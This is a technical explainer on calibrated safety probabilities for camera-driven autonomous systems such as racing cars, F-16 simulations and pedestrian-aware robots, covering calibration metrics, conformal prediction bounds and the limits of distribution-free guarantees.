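# Calibrated safety probabilities for learned autonomous systems, with and without a model of the dynamics

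## What is a calibrated safety probability, and what can be guaranteed about it?

A calibrated safety probability is an estimate, made while a robot, car or aircraft is operating, of the chance that it will stay safe over the next few seconds. Calibrated means that the machine stays safe on nine in ten of the occasions when the estimate is 0.9. Such estimates are needed more now that machines use learned controllers, which are neural networks that turn camera images or other sensor readings directly into commands. Engineers can rarely tell when such a network will fail by examining its internals, so they add a second program, called a predictor or monitor, that estimates the chance of staying safe from the same sensor readings. A human or automatic supervisor can then slow the vehicle, sound an alarm or take over in time.

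The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, a 1982 paper by the statistician Philip Dawid, describes how to check a forecaster: take all the days given the same chance of rain and compute the proportion on which it rained. The forecaster is well calibrated if these proportions equal the forecasts. For a car, the harder questions are what anyone can prove about a safety probability in advance, and whether the proof needs a mathematical model of how the car moves.

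### A car, a camera and a track

Take a racing car that drives itself round a track by camera. At each time step i the car has a physical *state* x_i, made up of its position, heading and speed. The camera delivers an *observation* y_i, an image of several thousand pixels. The *controller* h, a trained neural network, turns the image into an *action* u_i, which is a steering angle and a throttle setting. The *dynamics model* f gives the next state from the present state and action, and the *observation model* o gives the image that the camera produces in each state:

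x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i),  y_i = o(x_i),  u_i = h(y_i).

A *run* is one execution of this loop from start to end. A *safety property* φ assigns 1 to every state in which the car is on the track and 0 to every other state. The *horizon* k is the number of future steps considered. The outcome S is 1 if the car is on the track at each of the next k steps and 0 otherwise.

The notation follows *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025). In that paper, the outcome is whether the car is safe at step i + k alone, so a car that runs wide and returns in time counts as safe. Here, S requires the car to be safe at every step up to the horizon, as in *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues, 2023).

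S can be random even if f and o are deterministic. Suppose an image shows a car entering a bend, which determines the car's position but not its speed. In 70% of the runs that produce this image, the car is slow and stays on the track. In the other 30%, it is fast and slides off. Given only the image, the chance of staying on the track is 0.7, even though the car's actual position and speed already determine the outcome. Mao and colleagues describe this with a belief distribution, the spread of states compatible with the images received. The true state is a draw from that distribution, so S is random too. Wheel slip and camera noise add ordinary randomness on top of this.

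The *safety chance* is then

q(y) = P(S = 1 | y),

where y stands for all the images the predictor has received so far. It depends on the information as much as on the car: a second image a moment later reveals the speed, and the 0.7 becomes a 1 or a 0. It also depends on the population of runs, since the same image would carry a lower chance if the car took bends fast more often. Future actions need no separate mention, because the controller stays as it is and its actions follow from the images to come.

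Papers have defined this probability in several ways. *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (2023), an earlier paper from the same laboratory, defines it as the chance that a racing car stays on the track for five seconds after an image is taken. *VLAConf* (2026) considers a robot that handles objects on verbal instruction, and defines it as the chance that the robot's current attempt will succeed, given the images and readings of its own posture so far.

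### Calibrated and conservative

A predictor outputs an estimate p̂ of the safety chance. It is *calibrated* if

P(S = 1 | p̂ = p) = p for every value p that it outputs,

and *conservative* if

P(S = 1 | p̂ = p) ≥ p for every such value.

Cleaveland and colleagues define both calibration and conservatism, and they aim for conservatism because overconfidence is the dangerous error in a monitor. A needless slow-down is less harmful than a crash. Every calibrated predictor is conservative, but a conservative predictor may not be calibrated. For example, a predictor that always outputs 0 is conservative however safe the car is. Neither property makes the car safer, and a car that leaves the track half the time can have a perfectly calibrated predictor.

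Exact equality is too much to ask of finite data. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, therefore work with an approximate version. A predictor is (ε, α)-calibrated if, with probability at least 1 − α,

|P(S = 1 | p̂) − p̂| ≤ ε.

Every predictor is (1, 0)-calibrated, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. A calibration guarantee is therefore uninformative unless it specifies an ε small enough to be useful.

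Engineers measure calibration on test data mainly with two scores. For the *expected calibration error* they sort n test predictions into bins of similar value. In bin j, which holds n_j predictions, they compare the mean prediction m_j with the fraction s_j of cases that stayed safe, and they average the gaps:

ECE = Σ_j (n_j / n) · |s_j − m_j|.

The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome:

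Brier = (1/n) Σ_i (p̂_i − S_i)².

The Brier score originated at the US Weather Bureau. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) addressed a dispute about how to grade forecasts that was already more than fifty years old. Lower is better for both scores, but they measure different things.

### Calibrated, and wrong in every situation

Suppose half of the car's situations are clear and half are foggy. The car always stays on the track in clear air, but only 80% of the time in fog. A monitor that always outputs 0.9 is perfectly calibrated, because the car stays safe in 90% of situations overall. But 0.9 is too low in clear air and too high in fog, where the car leaves the track twice as often as the monitor implies. The monitor is also conservative by the definition above, so conservatism doesn't protect the car in fog either.

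Here is how that monitor compares with three others, when each distinct output has a bin to itself:

| Monitor's output | Calibrated | Conservative | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 always | yes | yes | 0 | 0.090 |
| 1.0 in clear air, 0.8 in fog | yes | yes | 0 | 0.080 |
| 1.0 in clear air, 0.75 in fog | no | yes | 0.025 | 0.081 |
| 0.5 always | no | yes | 0.4 | 0.250 |

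The expected calibration error is the same for the useless constant 0.9 and the ideal monitor that outputs 1.0 and 0.8. The ideal monitor has a lower Brier score, but only by 0.01. The monitor that outputs 0.75 in fog also has a lower Brier score than the constant, even though it is worse calibrated, because it separates fog from clear air. Mao and colleagues' statement that lower values of either score indicate better-calibrated predictions is therefore not quite right for the Brier score.

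*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) explains the missing 0.01 by splitting the expected Brier score into a calibration loss, a *grouping loss* and an irreducible loss. The grouping loss is the variance of the true chances among cases that receive the same prediction. For the constant 0.9, the true chances are 1.0 and 0.8, each 0.1 away from their mean, so the grouping loss is 0.1² = 0.01. The irreducible loss, 0.08, comes from the randomness of the outcome in fog and would remain for any monitor that has only this information. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) instead writes the score as the variance of the outcome, minus the *sharpness* of the predictor, plus its calibration loss. Sharpness is the part of the variance in outcomes that the predictions account for, so it is zero for a constant predictor.

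One cannot tell from a Brier score alone how much of it is avoidable. Perez-Lebel and colleagues give the example of a score of 0.15, which could come from a predictor with the best possible probabilities or from one with poor ones.

Calibration error also has a weakness, because errors within a bin can cancel. For example, a faulty monitor might output 0.8 in clear air and 1.0 in fog, the reverse of the true probabilities. If a single bin runs from 0.8 to 1.0, the mean prediction and the fraction safe are both 0.9, so the expected calibration error is zero. With bins narrow enough to separate the two outputs, it is 0.2.

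Gupta and colleagues prove that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when, for some grouping of the observations, its output is the average outcome within each group. The output is the base rate, 0.9, if all observations are in one group, and q(y) if each observation is its own group. Both predictors are perfectly calibrated, as are those given by any grouping in between, so calibration alone does not determine how finely a predictor distinguishes situations.

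Real systems show the same pattern. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) tested a pedestrian detector on driving images. It found 65.3% of all 24,650 pedestrians and 65.0% of those in clear daytime conditions. In fog at dawn or dusk it found 5 of 22, which their method, starting from a uniform prior, turns into an estimate of 0.25. With so few cases, the posterior distribution has a standard deviation of about 0.09, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but there is little doubt that detection was worse. The test measured detection rather than accident avoidance, but the same arithmetic applies to both. Fog at dawn or dusk is so rare in the data that failures there barely change the pooled figure. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes more generally that calibration in the aggregate does not guarantee calibration in rare, safety-critical subgroups.

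### Marginal, binned and pointwise guarantees

The fog example shows that when we say the probability comes with a guarantee, we also need to specify which situations the guarantee averages over.

A *marginal* guarantee averages over everything the car meets. For the racing car, it might state that in a situation drawn at random, the car stays on the track with probability at least 0.88. The basic form of conformal prediction, a method that ranks errors on held-out data to bound the next one, gives this type of guarantee. Marginal guarantees suit fleet certification, because an authority deciding whether ten thousand cars may operate cares about the total number of departures from the track, whether they happen in fog or in sunshine. But the average probability of staying on the track depends on the mix of conditions. If the same cars were sent to a place with fog 80% of the time, it would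 fall from 0.9 to 0.84. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) stress that such guarantees hold on average over a population, while many users want to know whether a prediction is valid for the individual case.

With a *binned* guarantee the average runs over a group of situations that received similar predictions. It bounds the gap between the mean prediction in the bin and the true average chance there:

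|P(S = 1 | p̂ in bin j) − m_j| ≤ c_j, with probability at least 1 − α.

Calibration is the limiting case in which each bin holds one value and c_j is zero. Binned guarantees give a designer the information needed to set an alarm. If the alarm sounds whenever the output drops below 0.85, the guarantees for outputs above 0.85 bound how many departures will come without warning. The alarm can still be poor even when the guarantees hold. A monitor that always outputs 0.9 satisfies them perfectly but never triggers the alarm, so the car leaves the track without warning one time in ten, whereas the ideal monitor triggers it in every patch of fog and misses no departures.

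A *pointwise* guarantee concerns the observation at hand:

|p̂(y) − q(y)| ≤ c for this particular y.

Someone deciding whether to take the wheel now, in this fog, needs a pointwise guarantee. Suppose taking over is worthwhile when the probability of staying safe is below 0.85. They should then take over at 0.8 but not at 0.9, and knowing that 0.9 is correct on average over foggy and clear moments does not help them decide. Even a pointwise guarantee is limited by what the sensors record. For the image of the bend, the guaranteed probability would be 0.7, although the car is in fact either certain to get round or certain to slide off.

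Gupta and colleagues distinguish between intervals that must contain the chance given the prediction, P(S = 1 | p̂), and intervals that must contain the chance given the observation, P(S = 1 | y). Only the second kind would reveal the problem with the constant prediction of 0.9. Such intervals are also far harder to obtain, and Barber and colleagues report that exact guarantees for individual observations are known to be impossible without assumptions about the distribution of the data.

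Some guarantees lie between the binned and the pointwise kind. Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, observe that a marginal guarantee can hold even when a particular decision is dangerous, because safe decisions elsewhere offset its risk in the average. In their example, a treatment policy is safe across all patients but unsafe for those it sends to surgery. They require the guarantee to hold separately for each action, and they restrict their method to a finite list of actions. Suppose the racing car slows down in fog and only in fog. It might meet a 90% safety requirement overall but fail the same requirement on the occasions when it slows down, so checking each action separately would reveal the problem. This helps us judge the rule "slow down in fog" as a policy, but it doesn't distinguish one foggy bend from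 another.

### A guarantee is not a good test score

A low calibration error on test data is a measurement, whereas a guarantee is a theorem whose conclusion covers situations not yet recorded, if its premises hold.

In *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of a safety predictor on a small physical car. They drove it round an indoor track under four conditions absent from its training: darkness, blur, disturbed steering and throttle commands, and processing delays. Without correction, the expected calibration error averaged 0.274. The best existing correction method reduced it to 0.184, and their own, which lowers confidence when the images look unusual, reduced it to 0.116. On ordinary test drives, their method's error was 0.121. An error of 0.116 still means that predicted probabilities and observed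 frequencies differ by almost 12 percentage points on average. The results also don't establish how well calibrated the predictor would be under another condition, such as a wet floor, and the team leaves guarantees for finite samples to future work.

A short argument can turn a calibration score into a guarantee. If 1,000 independent runs from one source receive the same prediction and 900 of them stay safe, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, puts the true average chance of staying safe within 0.043 of 0.9 with 95% confidence. This guarantee requires that the runs be independent and that future runs come from the same source. The 22,253 frames from the four test conditions are not independent as they stand, because consecutive frames of one drive are nearly identical.

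A theorem can also be true but useless, such as the theorem that every predictor is (1, 0)-calibrated. An engineer may reasonably prefer a predictor with an excellent record and no proven error bound to one with a proven bound of 0.4.

### The claim that guarantees need a model

The literature uses the terms "model-based" and "model-free" loosely. Here, a guarantee is *model-based* if its derivation uses an explicit dynamics model, known in whole or in part. A setting is *model-free* if it has neither an explicit dynamics model nor an explicit observation model. A model-free method may still use learned networks, provided that the guarantee does not depend on their accuracy. The confusion comes mostly from *world models*, neural networks trained to forecast future images or compressed versions of them. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin call world models a model-based approach, as is common in work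 on training controllers, but describe their own setting as model-free even though they use world models in it. Their setting is also model-free by the definitions above, since f and o remain unknown and a learned forecast may be wrong to any degree.

Even a model-free method requires someone to establish whether each recorded run was safe. For the indoor car, an overhead camera tracked a coloured marker and measured the distance from the centre of the track. That camera is not available when the car is in use.

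Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin say that obtaining calibration guarantees for safety chances is feasible but "requires a low-dimensional model-based setting". To the best of their knowledge, "such guarantees have not been instantiated in a model-free autonomy setting". "Low-dimensional" means that the state consists of a few physical quantities, such as position and speed, rather than an image of thousands of pixels. A system can have a low-dimensional state without having a model. For example, an engineer may log a car's position and speed precisely but have no equation for how its tyres grip.

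The remark about what had been instantiated describes the literature as of 2025. The word "requires" is stronger, and read literally it conflicts with the rest of the paper, which presents its own guarantee without f or o. The charitable reading is that earlier guarantees had all relied on a model. Whether they had to depends on the kind of guarantee. The paper's stated goal is a pointwise interval around the chance given the images, whereas its theorem bounds the average error within a bin. A binned guarantee without a model would therefore leave open whether a pointwise one needs a model. Cleaveland and colleagues, one of the two model-based works the paper cites, prove that their monitor is conservative, but they assume that their simplified model is conservative and that the component estimating the car's state is well calibrated, so part of the difficulty remains in the assumptions.

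## How does conformal prediction turn past runs into a safety guarantee?

Conformal prediction bounds a predictor's next error without using a dynamics model, so it is an obvious way to test whether safety guarantees need one. Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out the framework in a 2005 book, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024). *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a survey for engineers, relies on the *split* version, which keeps some runs out of training and uses them for calibration. The full version uses every run for both training and calibration, but engineers would have to retrain the network for each outcome they consider.

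### From recorded runs to a bound

Suppose the racing car's engineers have several hundred recorded runs and have trained a network to predict the *margin* from camera images taken as the car enters a certain bend. The margin is the smallest distance between the car and the edge of the track over the next five seconds, and it is negative if the car leaves the track. Split conformal prediction then has four steps.

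1. Set aside n runs that played no part in training. These are the calibration set.
2. Give each of them a nonconformity score. Here the score is R_i = predicted margin − actual margin, which is positive when the network was too optimistic.
3. Choose a tolerable failure probability δ, sort the scores, and take the r-th smallest, where r = ⌈(n+1)(1−δ)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score C.
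4. On a new run, subtract C from the predicted margin. The actual margin is at least this large with probability at least 1 − δ.

With 99 calibration runs and δ = 0.1, r is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.4 metres and the network predicts a margin of 0.7 metres on a new run, the lower bound is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 metres. This bound is positive, so the engineers can declare the run safe at the 90% level.

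The proof assumes only that the n calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable. Runs drawn at random without replacement from a finite archive are also exchangeable, although they are not independent.

Put the new score R_{n+1} among the n calibration scores, and suppose that no two are equal. By exchangeability, the new score is as likely to be the smallest of the n + 1 as the second smallest or the largest, so each rank has probability 1/(n+1). The new score is at most C exactly when fewer than r calibration scores lie below it, which is to say when its rank is r or lower. Hence

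P(R_{n+1} ≤ C) = r/(n+1) ≥ 1 − δ.

For the 99 runs, this probability is 90/100. Ties can only raise it. Without ties, it is also less than 1 − δ + 1/(n+1), so it stays close to 1 − δ. The "+1" in the formula counts the new run. With 100 calibration runs, the 90th smallest score would give a probability of only 90/101, or about 0.891, so the formula selects the 91st.

This argument requires no assumptions about tyres, cameras or the shape of the error distribution, and it holds however inaccurate the network is. If the network outputs random margins, the bound is still valid, but C is large and the bound is too low to be useful. Angelopoulos and his co-authors call the choice of score the most important decision in applying the method, because a poor score gives regions that are valid but uninformative.

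There is a minimum number of runs. If r exceeds n, no calibration score is large enough and C has to be infinite. The condition r ≤ n works out as

n ≥ (1−δ)/δ,

which is 9 runs for δ = 0.1, 19 for δ = 0.05 and 999 for δ = 0.001. At the minimum, C is simply the worst error on record.

### The luck of the calibration set

The 90% in the example is an average over both new runs and calibration sets. An engineer has only one calibration set and will use it for every later run, so the *coverage* of that set, the fraction of future runs whose score is at most C, may be above or below 0.9.

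If the runs are independent and the scores have a continuous distribution, the coverage follows a Beta(r, n + 1 − r) distribution. For 99 runs and δ = 0.1 this is Beta(90, 10), with mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.03. About 46% of calibration sets give a coverage below 0.9, and about 6% give one below 0.85. With 999 runs the standard deviation falls to 0.0095. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) states more generally that the marginal guarantee fixes only the mean of the coverage distribution, while the lower tail determines how often an engineer draws a bad calibration set.

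Engineers who want more assurance about their own calibration set can choose a higher-ranked score as the bound. If they take the 95th smallest of the 99 scores instead of the 90th, the coverage follows Beta(95, 5) and is at least 0.9 for about 97% of calibration sets. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) uses the inverse of the Beta distribution to find how many calibration runs a desired assurance requires. The survey by Lindemann and colleagues also gives a simpler but much cruder recipe from Hoeffding's inequality, which raises the level from 1 − δ to 1 − δ + √(ln(1/β)/(2n)), where β is the accepted chance of a bad calibration set. For 99 runs and β = 0.05, the raised level is 1.02, which no finite bound can meet.

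The average coverage is easy to check by simulation. In the survey, a simulated robot has to reach two places that it locates only through noisy sensors. With a coverage target of 95%, the team drew 500 fresh calibration sets at each of three sizes (100, 500 and 1,000). The measured coverage was 96.3%, 94.7% and 95.7%, respectively, all within sampling error of the target.

### Why a run counts once

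A five-second stretch at 40 images a second contains 200 time steps, so five runs yield 1,000 prediction errors. The steps of one run share the same tyres, light and entry speed, so their errors can't be treated as separate calibration points. In the extreme case, the error is constant within each run, and the 1,000 errors contain only five different values. A new run then exceeds the largest of them with probability 1/6, which means the coverage is 83%. If the engineers counted every time step as a calibration point, they would have just enough points for δ = 0.001 and would wrongly expect 99.9% coverage.

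Using whole runs as the data points avoids this, since reordering the runs doesn't change their joint distribution, however strongly the steps within each run depend on each other. The score then has to summarize each run in one number, as the margin above did by taking the minimum over five seconds. If the network forecasts positions, engineers need a bound that holds at all k steps of the horizon simultaneously, and they have two main ways to get it.

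One way to cover all k steps of a run is to bound each step separately at the stricter level δ/k. The chance that at least one bound fails is no more than the sum of the individual chances, so it is at most δ. This *union bound* requires at least k/δ − 1 runs. For 200 steps and δ = 0.05, that is 3,999 runs, compared with 19 for a single score.

The other is to take the largest error over the horizon as the score. This gives a bound of equal width at every step, although forecasts one step ahead are usually far better than forecasts 200 steps ahead. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (2023) therefore weights the error at each step before taking the maximum, and optimises the weights to keep the regions small. The weights come from a separate calibration set. If the same runs determined both the weights and C, they would have influenced their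 own scores in a way that the new run had not, and exchangeability would fail.

### Verdicts on a run in progress

Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022) used these ideas in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* to judge a run while it is under way. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for requirements that extend over time, such as "the altitude stays above 750 metres for the next two seconds". Every requirement has a *robustness* ρ, a signed margin of safety that is positive when the run satisfies the requirement. If a requirement must hold throughout a period, ρ is the smallest margin over that period. If two requirements are joined by "and", ρ is the smaller of their two values.

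The *direct* method uses a neural network for sequences to forecast the coming states from those observed so far. The predicted robustness ρ̂ is computed from this forecast. The score is ρ̂ − ρ, the predicted robustness minus the actual robustness, as with the racing car's margin, and C is the r-th smallest score. The monitor declares the run safe if ρ̂ > C. Because the network predicts states rather than whether the run is safe, an engineer can change the requirement by recomputing the scores, without retraining the network.

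The *indirect* method first uses the union bound over the horizon to put a ball around each forecast state, then computes the worst robustness that any states inside the balls could produce. It needs more data and gives more cautious results, but it lets the engineer see which part of a requirement is at risk of being violated and when.

The theorem for the direct method states that if ρ̂ > C, the requirement holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The team notes that the probabilities are unconditional. The proof bounds the chance that a run has an error above C, so at most a fraction δ of *all* runs are declared safe and then fail. The failure rate among the runs declared safe can be higher. If a monitor with δ = 0.05 declares only one run in ten safe, half of those could fail without contradicting the theorem.

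The first test used a simulator of the F-16 fighter aircraft manoeuvring to avoid hitting the ground, with random initial speed, attitude and altitude. The team trained the network on 1,520 flights, calibrated on 5,680 and tested on 100. At 2.3 seconds into each flight, the monitor predicted whether the aircraft would stay above 750 metres for the next two seconds, or 200 steps. For the direct method, C was the 5,397th smallest score. For the indirect method, the union bound lowered δ to 0.00025 per step, so the radius of each ball was the largest of the 5,680 calibration errors at that step.

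In the second test, two learned controllers steered a car round a long left-hand bend in the driving simulator CARLA. One had learned by imitation, the other used a control barrier function, a mathematical condition meant to keep the car within safe states. Each controller had 700 training runs, 200 calibration runs and 100 test runs. One requirement limited the deviation from the lane centre to 2.25. The other concerned recovery: after any deviation of 1.25 or more, a five-second period below 1.25 had to begin within five seconds. Here are the results of the direct method at a target of 95%:

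| System and requirement | Test runs with error at most C | Runs declared safe that then failed |
|---|---|---|
| F-16, altitude | 96 of 100 | 0 |
| Car, imitation, deviation | 95 of 100 | 1 |
| Car, barrier function, deviation | 95 of 100 | 0 |
| Car, imitation, recovery | 98 of 100 | 1 |
| Car, barrier function, recovery | 92 of 100 | 2 |

Covering 92 of the 100 test runs is consistent with the guarantee, even though the expected number is 95. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that coverage measured on a finite test set follows a Beta-Binomial distribution, which accounts for random variation in both the calibration set and the test set. For 200 calibration runs and 100 test runs, the standard deviation is about 2.7 runs, so 92 is little more than one standard deviation below 95. With this much variation, these tests could not have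 revealed a modest shortfall in coverage.

The team did not try the indirect method on the car because CARLA runs in real time and calibration runs are slow to collect. At δ = 0.05, 200 runs would have covered a horizon of ten steps.

The method doesn't use a dynamics model, but it assumes that the state is measured. The measured state is the aircraft's altitude in one test and the car's lane deviation and heading in the other. Calibration runs and new runs must come from the same distribution, and the requirement must concern a bounded period. The guarantee applies only at one moment fixed in advance, such as 2.3 seconds into the flight. If a monitor repeats its judgement at every step, the probability that it is wrong at least once can exceed δ unless the score covers all those moments.

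The tests use measured states mainly for convenience, and the proof does not require them. A network could take camera images as input, as long as someone recorded the true robustness of each calibration run. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) moves monitoring in this direction and reports results at a failure level of 0.10 for calibration by whole episodes and for calibration at random times.

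### Planning a path among pedestrians

In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022), Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues use the bound to shape the robot's path, whereas a monitor leaves the controller unchanged. The robot moves among pedestrians whose intentions it does not know. A network forecasts their positions, and the score at each future step is the largest distance between any pedestrian's forecast and actual positions. The calibration scores come from recorded pedestrian trajectories. A union bound over the length of the mission then gives a radius for each step.

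The planner keeps the robot away from each forecast position by at least the radius plus a safety distance. If the safety distance is 0.5 metres and the radius two steps ahead is 0.8 metres, the planned path at that step stays at least 1.3 metres from every forecast position. As long as the pedestrians end up within 0.8 metres of their forecasts, the robot is at least 0.5 metres from each of them. All the radii hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ, so the robot keeps the safety distance at every step with at least that probability.

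A path fixed at the start is more conservative than necessary because forecasts for the distant future have large radii. The team therefore has the robot replan at every step and carry out only the first action of each plan, which is called model predictive control. Each action then depends on a forecast one step ahead, and the proof requires only those forecasts to stay within their radii. The proof also assumes that the planner finds an admissible path every time, so the theorem gives no guarantee if the radii block every path.

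The team first tested this on synthetic data, with three simulated pedestrians, 2,000 calibration trajectories, a horizon of 20 steps and δ = 0.05. In 498 of 500 test trajectories (99.6%), all the forecasts made at the start stayed within their radii. The theorem guarantees 95%, and the difference reflects how conservative a union bound can be. Replanning lowered the average cost, which is based on speed and distance travelled, from 414 to 367.

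A second test put a car at a CARLA intersection with four pedestrians for 30 seconds. The controller planned twice a second and used 1,500 calibration trajectories. The car broke the safety distance in one of 100 runs, which is a good result for the controller. Lindemann and colleagues take this as confirmation of the theorem, but it is weak evidence about the guarantee because the experiment departed from the theorem's conditions. To save data, they computed the radii for a mission of 30 steps, although the runs lasted 60. For each look-ahead, they used the smallest radius found at any time in the run, but the theorem requires the radius for the current time. They also let the planner relax the distance constraint when necessary, because its simple equations for the car did not match CARLA's.

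The proof's largest assumption is that the robot's own dynamics f are known exactly, so the robot follows its planned path. Conformal prediction replaces a model of the pedestrians, but the method still needs a model of the robot. It also assumes that the robot can measure everyone's position and that the pedestrians do not react to it. Lindemann and colleagues consider this last assumption approximately true for a car that drives cautiously, but when a pedestrian steps back from an approaching car, their motion no longer follows the distribution that the calibration set came from.

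Later work makes different assumptions about which parts are known. Muthali, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reachability Calibration with Conformal Prediction*, also assume a dynamics model for every other vehicle. They bound the errors in each vehicle's forecast steering and acceleration, and compute which positions it could physically reach. Their sets exclude impossible movements but depend on an additional model that may be wrong. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) adds two planning methods for moving obstacles, and *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) extends the bound to the gap between the robot's planned and actual path.

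Vahs, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Robust MPPI for Safe Online Learning of Unknown Parameters*, rely least on recorded data. They know the form of the robot's dynamics but not every parameter; in one experiment, a small quadrotor carries a load on a cable of unknown length. While the robot moves, their controller maintains a set of plausible parameter values, draws samples from it, and simulates a candidate path under each. The score for each simulation is the negative of the smallest margin along the path, so one number covers the whole horizon and nineteen simulations are enough for a 95% level. In simulation and on hardware, the controller succeeded more often than the alternatives they compared it with.

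The nineteen calibration runs here are simulated in a fraction of a second, whereas recording them at the track would take a day. But the real run is exchangeable with the simulated ones only if the model is right and its parameters follow the estimated distribution. Recorded runs would have been exchangeable with it without relying on a model. Vahs and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is approximate and that the guarantee may occasionally fail for this reason.

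### A fixed level is not a safety chance

In all of these methods, the engineer chooses a level, say 95%, and gets a region or a verdict at that level. The region moves with the forecast and, with a suitable score, can also widen in fog, but the level stays fixed. The methods don't estimate the current chance of staying on the track, so a supervisor can't use them to find out whether it is 0.99 or 0.7.

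Lindemann and colleagues suggest searching for the smallest δ at which the monitor still declares the run safe. Reporting 1 − δ would then give a number that varies from run to run, but that number need not be calibrated, because their theorem holds for a δ fixed beforehand.

Half of the racing car's runs now take place in fog. In clear air, the network predicts a margin of 2 metres and never overestimates by as much as 0.5 metres. In fog, it predicts 0.5 metres, and in 20% of foggy runs it overestimates by more than that, so the car leaves the track. Over all calibration runs, 10% of the errors exceed 0.5 metres. The search therefore returns about 0.9 for every foggy run, but the true chance of staying on the track is 0.8. Only foggy runs receive 0.9, so the number is neither calibrated nor conservative, even though the guarantee at any fixed level still holds.

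The engineers could fix this case by ranking the errors from foggy runs separately. The same problem would then arise with thick and thin fog, and with fast and slow cars in thick fog. Each split leaves fewer runs per group, and without further assumptions, no finite data set allows enough splits to give a guarantee for each individual observation.

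## What can recorded data alone establish about the chance of a violation?

Split conformal prediction bounds an outcome, such as the racing car's margin. Engineers can check this bound on held-out runs because the outcomes are recorded. They can't observe a run's safety chance. If a car stays on the track after a foggy image, the recording is the same whether its chance of doing so was 0.99 or 0.6. Engineers can only infer the chance from other runs with similar images, so they have to decide how similar two images must be before the outcome of one run counts as evidence about the other.

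Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, worked out what remains possible if they assume nothing about this.

### An interval for the chance must also contain the outcome

Suppose engineers have n independent runs, each with its images y and its outcome S. From these runs they build a procedure that gives an interval C(y) for the safety chance q(y) of any new observation. They want

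P(q(y) ∈ C(y)) ≥ 1 − α for every possible distribution of images and outcomes,

where the probability covers both the recorded runs and the new one. This asks for less than a pointwise guarantee. The interval may be wrong for some images every time, as long as it is right for a fraction 1 − α of cases overall.

Barber's theorem states that if observations never repeat exactly, any procedure that meets this demand also satisfies P(S ∈ C(y)) ≥ 1 − α. The interval for the chance must therefore also contain the outcome S, which is always 0 or 1, with probability at least 1 − α. An interval from 0.45 to 0.55 always misses the outcome because it contains neither value.

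The proof compares two situations that produce the same recordings. On a *coin-flip track*, the car's chance of staying on the track is exactly 0.5 after every image. On a *fixed-fate track*, the car sees only images from a list of M, drawn beforehand from the same source, and a single coin toss has assigned each image heads or tails. The car always stays on the track after a heads image and always leaves it after a tails image, so every safety chance is 1 or 0.

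If the list is much longer than n², the engineers will almost certainly never see an image twice, since the probability of a repeat is at most n²/M. Without repeats, both tracks yield a series of new images, about half of them followed by a departure, and no statistical method can determine which track produced the recordings. On the fixed-fate track, the chance equals the outcome, so a valid 95% interval contains the outcome 95% of the time. The same procedure must also contain the outcome 95% of the time on the coin-flip track, apart from a correction of n²/M, which approaches zero as the list grows. Since the next outcome on that track is a fair coin toss, the interval can contain it that often only if it includes both 0 and 1 in at least 90% of cases.

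Collecting more runs does not help, because for any n there is a longer list. A procedure that has to be valid on every track cannot give narrow intervals even on the coin-flip track, which is as simple as a track can be.

### How wide the intervals have to be

Suppose instead that each image on the list has its own chance of a violation, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, rather than a chance of exactly 0 or 1. The average is still 0.5, so the recordings still look like coin flips. Because an image's chance is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, an interval that contains it 95% of the time must be at least 0.95 wide on average.

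For a track where the safety chance is the same after every image, let r be the safety chance or the failure chance, whichever is smaller. For α below 0.5, the average width is at least

1 − α/(2r) if r > α, and r/(2α) if r ≤ α.

At 95% confidence, this gives:

| True safety chance, the same everywhere | Smallest possible average width |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | 0.875 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 |
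| 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 |

The figure for 0.99 comes from a list in which 90% of the images are perfectly safe and the other 10% have chances of staying safe spread evenly between 0.8 and 1, which keeps the overall chance at 0.99. The interval may miss the true chance in 5% of all cases, so it must contain the true chance for at least half of the doubtful images. Because the recordings don't show which images are doubtful or where in the range their chances lie, the interval must cover half of the range on average, a width of 0.10.

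The bottom rows are encouraging for a supervisor who takes over below 0.85, because an interval from 0.99 to 1 is good enough for that decision. But when the chance of staying safe is 0.95 or more, the minimum width is ten times the chance of failure. If the car fails once in a thousand runs, an interval of width 0.01 still allows for one failure in a hundred.

If a car is always safe in clear air, safe 80% of the time in fog, and drives equally often in both, the formula behind the table gives an average interval width of at least 0.375. The best procedure achieves this minimum with a width of zero in clear air and 0.75 in fog, so its intervals are least precise in fog, where the supervisor needs them most.

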